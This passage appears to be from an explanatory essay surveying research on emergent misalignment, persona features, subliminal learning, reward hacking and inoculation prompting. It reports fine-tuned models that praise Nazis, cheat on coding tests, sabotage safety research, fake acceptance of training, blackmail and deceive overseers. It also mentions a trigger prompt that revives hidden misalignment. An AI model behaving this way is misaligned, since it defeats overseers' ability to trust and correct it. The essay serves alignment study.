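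Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because the grader returned only a number, the model could not have picked up traces of a misaligned character by imitating another model's answers. The link between wrong answers and broader misconduct must already have existed inside the model.

### A feature with several effects

Wang and colleagues looked for that link with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few features from a large list, in this case 2.1 million. They picked out the features that had become most active after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one by adding the feature's pattern to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote.

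Ten features most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers called the toxic persona, normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including bad ones, from the text it first trains on. Strengthening a bad character lowers the loss in fine-tuning by making insecure code more likely, but it also makes the model talk like a villain on other topics, for example by praising Nazis. This is close to pleiotropy, where one gene has several effects. The bad character is a driver, because its effect on the code reduced the loss, and the praise for Nazis is a passenger.

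A small example shows why training might strengthen the persona when it could just teach the model to write insecure code. Suppose the tendency to write insecure code is 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is the strength of the persona and *b* affects only code. Training minimises (3*a* + *b* − 1)². If both start at zero, gradient descent moves *a* three times as fast as *b* and stops at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The persona then supplies nine tenths of the tendency, even though *b* could have supplied all of it. If the user asks for insecure code and the request contributes 0.9, only 0.1 is left to learn, so *a* stops at 0.03, a tenth of its earlier value.

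Other work suggests that the link existed before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Characters who do one bad thing in a story tend to do others, so a network that predicts stories can use one feature for all of them. The correlation between bad behaviours in the text seems to have become a shared cause in the network, as if linkage had turned into pleiotropy.

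In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly. None of the learning schedules they tried clearly produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three attention heads associated with misalignment were in the same locations in separately fine-tuned models, and that one model's activations there could partly replace another's.

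The comparison with a single gene is still too simple. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. Different training sets also strengthened different mixtures of features. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the model could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick realignment with about 120 examples of secure code.

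### When the link depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
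| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The helpful conversations had taught the models to show the misalignment only in contexts that resembled the bad examples, but had not removed it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

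The educational control had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational examples seemed fine on the usual questions, but misbehaved when the researchers said that a question was for educational purposes. So, at least in that model, the innocent context had weakened the link between the trained behaviour and the untrained misbehaviour without removing it.

### Preferences in strings of numbers

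In the insecure-code experiments, it is understandable that one kind of harm would come with another. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

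In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 10,000 lists of numbers per teacher. They asked the model 50 questions about favourite animals, 100 times each. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the figure depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. One version told the model it was Qwen, and another told it that it was ChatGPT.

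| Prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

So the love of wolves, like the misalignment, appears mainly in contexts that resemble training. It also depends on the training method. These experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

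Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, as does paraphrasing in experiments that use text. The numbers therefore don't encode "wolf" in a form that another model could read.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting model matters. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss *L*. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. Ignoring terms that are negligible for small steps, the student's step can't raise *L*, and it lowers *L* unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs stayed the same.

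The proof is short if the student minimises half its squared error. Let *d* be the teacher's change in weights, and let *J* list how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs have moved by *Jd*. The student's step is *αJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *α* is the step size. Multiplying this step by *d*, weight by weight, and adding up gives

*d* · *αJ*ᵀ*Jd* = *α*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The teacher moved in the direction in which *L* falls fastest. Any small step with a positive component in that direction also lowers *L*.

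Suppose a model has two weights. The numbers it writes depend on *w*₁ + *w*₂, and its love of wolves depends on 3*w*₁ − *w*₂. Training the teacher to love wolves changes its weights by 0.3 and −0.1, so its love of wolves rises by 1.0 and its number output by 0.2. A student with the same starting model is then trained only on the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.1 to match the teacher's output. The student's love of wolves therefore rises by 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. In a student with a different starting model, love of wolves might instead depend on *w*₂ − 3*w*₁, and the same weight changes would reduce it.

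The guarantee covers one step, but real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that as a teacher moves further from its starting point, its signal at first becomes clearer, but a student may then recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used another of Cloud's experiments to test what happens over many steps. A small network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the ten. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digits, the student recognises 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for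 guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that helped the student copy the extra outputs with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two directions were nearly at right angles, but on 78% of steps they agreed slightly. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit recognition fell to 10%. The student still copied the extra outputs just as well, so the ability to read digits was purely a hitchhiker. Likewise, the student in the two-weight example could have matched the numbers exactly without changing its preference for wolves, by raising *w*₁ by 0.05 and *w*₂ by 0.15.

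Kitkana and Arora also tried a published remedy that only weakens the link, by holding the student close to its starting point early in training. It did not work, and the student still recognised 49% of digits.

### Is subliminal learning like linkage?

A neutral variant spreads with a helpful mutation because the two happened to start on the same chromosome, and in another population the same mutation may have different neighbours. In a similar way, training on a pattern of numbers gives a model a love of wolves only if the model has a particular starting point. No one could predict this connection from the numbers or the wolves without examining the model.

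The mechanism is more like pleiotropy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a teacher model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to its activations. Fine-tuning a student model on numbers the teacher wrote gives the student a similar pattern. When the researchers removed the pattern from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost no preference. When they instead reversed the student's change along its own pattern, more than half of the preference disappeared.

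Training strengthens the pattern because the pattern shifts which numbers the model writes, and the pattern also makes the model prefer cats. If a pattern doesn't affect the model's choice of animal, training on the numbers brings no noticeable preference with it. For four of the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried, including frogs and giraffes, adding the pattern never made the model choose that animal, and students did not acquire the preference either. Adding a model's own pattern for a trait also helped it to predict numbers it had written under that trait, but helped less reliably with numbers from a different model, and in one pairing made the predictions worse. This helps to explain why preferences don't spread between different models.

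Copying and digit recognition share weights, but Kitkana and Arora separated them with no drawback. Haemoglobin S, by contrast, can't protect against malaria without also causing sickle-cell disease in people with two copies. In genetics, recombination separates linked variants by chance. Ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent, so linked behaviours stay together until someone changes the training to separate them.

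Related preferences can also transfer together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that students sometimes came to prefer something similar to what the teacher preferred, and that the preferences formed clusters. Which untrained traits come along therefore depends partly on how the model organises its concepts, as in emergent misalignment.

Filtering also fails to remove some traits in commercial development. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on a teacher model's answers. The model was confused about dates and was willing to blackmail someone in a contrived test, and both traits came largely from the teacher. For small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out did not. Perhaps the remaining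 answers still carried the traits, and the new teacher's answers counteracted them. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data were responsible, so it is unclear whether this was subliminal learning.

### Cheating on coding tests

In another 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Developers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task. The model went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to accept its training while reasoning about harmful goals. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct largely disappeared.

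Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described two ways to cheat, one of which was ending the program before any test runs. They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail. Misconduct rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The five cheating runs ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated but scored about the same as models that didn't cheat.

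If cheating and sabotage went together because both use the same skill at finding loopholes, sabotage should still have increased when cheating was permitted, since permission doesn't make that skill less useful. It didn't, which suggests that the two are linked by what cheating implies about the kind of assistant that does it. Cheating makes an assistant resemble a villain only when it goes against its developers' wishes.

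Another possible explanation is that permission makes cheating more likely from the start, so training has less to change, as in the persona example. If this were the full explanation, anything else that made cheating easier to learn should also protect the model. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model defended this view in debate and learned to cheat faster, but its misconduct scores were higher than without the documents, between 0.37 and 0.55.

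That result also shows that a model can express a belief without the belief affecting what it learns later. The documents did have an effect when they created a new link. Models trained on documents that connected reward hacking with certain ethical positions adopted those positions when they learned to cheat. Researchers can thus choose in advance some of the traits that accompany a trained behaviour, though they find it harder to remove existing ones.

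Inoculation prompting may also hide some misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), inoculated models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and even telling them that they write secure code had some effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own answers or when the examples included reasoning, conditions closer to reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad examples with an invented word. Prompts containing that word increased misalignment, often even when they negated it, because the models had learned to respond to the word more than to the permission it expressed.

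Cheating doesn't always bring other misconduct with it. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it deceived people and undermined oversight more often, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports no extreme behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. But one of the researchers later agreed that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

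Training arguably rewarded some of the behaviours that came along with cheating. A program that fakes a passing result deceives whoever reads that result, so deception elsewhere may be the rewarded behaviour appearing in a new setting. Blackmail is a better candidate for a hitchhiking trait, because training didn't reward it and it disappeared when the developers allowed the cheating.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

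*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in one area improves it in others. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that called for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

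The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built independently, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines.

A stricter version trained a model only on conversations about health, and that model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse test, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations, so overlap in subject matter can't explain the gains in either test.

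If the training strengthened one general disposition to be honest, honest programming is the rewarded trait itself, in a setting that the training didn't cover. If the training taught several separate habits, and cheating fell only because these behaviours share weights, honest programming is a passenger. The OpenAI study offers some evidence of a general disposition. Across the company's models, scores on different alignment evaluations tended to rise together, and the strongest common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. But the average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.1, so most of what they measure is not shared.

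The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from the rewards, because the health model differed from the baseline in both the conversations it was trained on and what the grader rewarded. Training a third model on the same conversations with ordinary rewards would separate the two effects.

In December 2026, Samyani and Jozdien's *Beneficial Trait RL* reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model improved in subjects it had not trained on and on separate alignment evaluations, and it was harder to corrupt by telling it to play a harmful character. The effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their invented conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Either would explain the weaker effects even if the traits are just as connected in those models.

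Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a clearer limit in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained older Claude models on cases much like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits of their behaviour did not. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

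Training on examples that closely resemble a test can reward a narrow habit, such as recognising that kind of scenario and giving the approved response. Training then selects for that habit, and the model may not gain a broader disposition that would bring other good behaviour with it. A habit of recognising test scenarios can't explain why the advice training helped, because advising a stranger looks quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. The reasons behind a good choice apply in both situations, so a model that learned those reasons could use them in either.

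Inoculation prompting could help test this explanation. OpenAI could repeat the health experiment while telling the model that honesty is only a rule of this exercise. If the model became just as honest in health conversations but its cheating at programming didn't fall, the spread would depend on the model treating honesty as part of its character. If its cheating still fell, a shared skill, such as checking claims against evidence, would be a better explanation.
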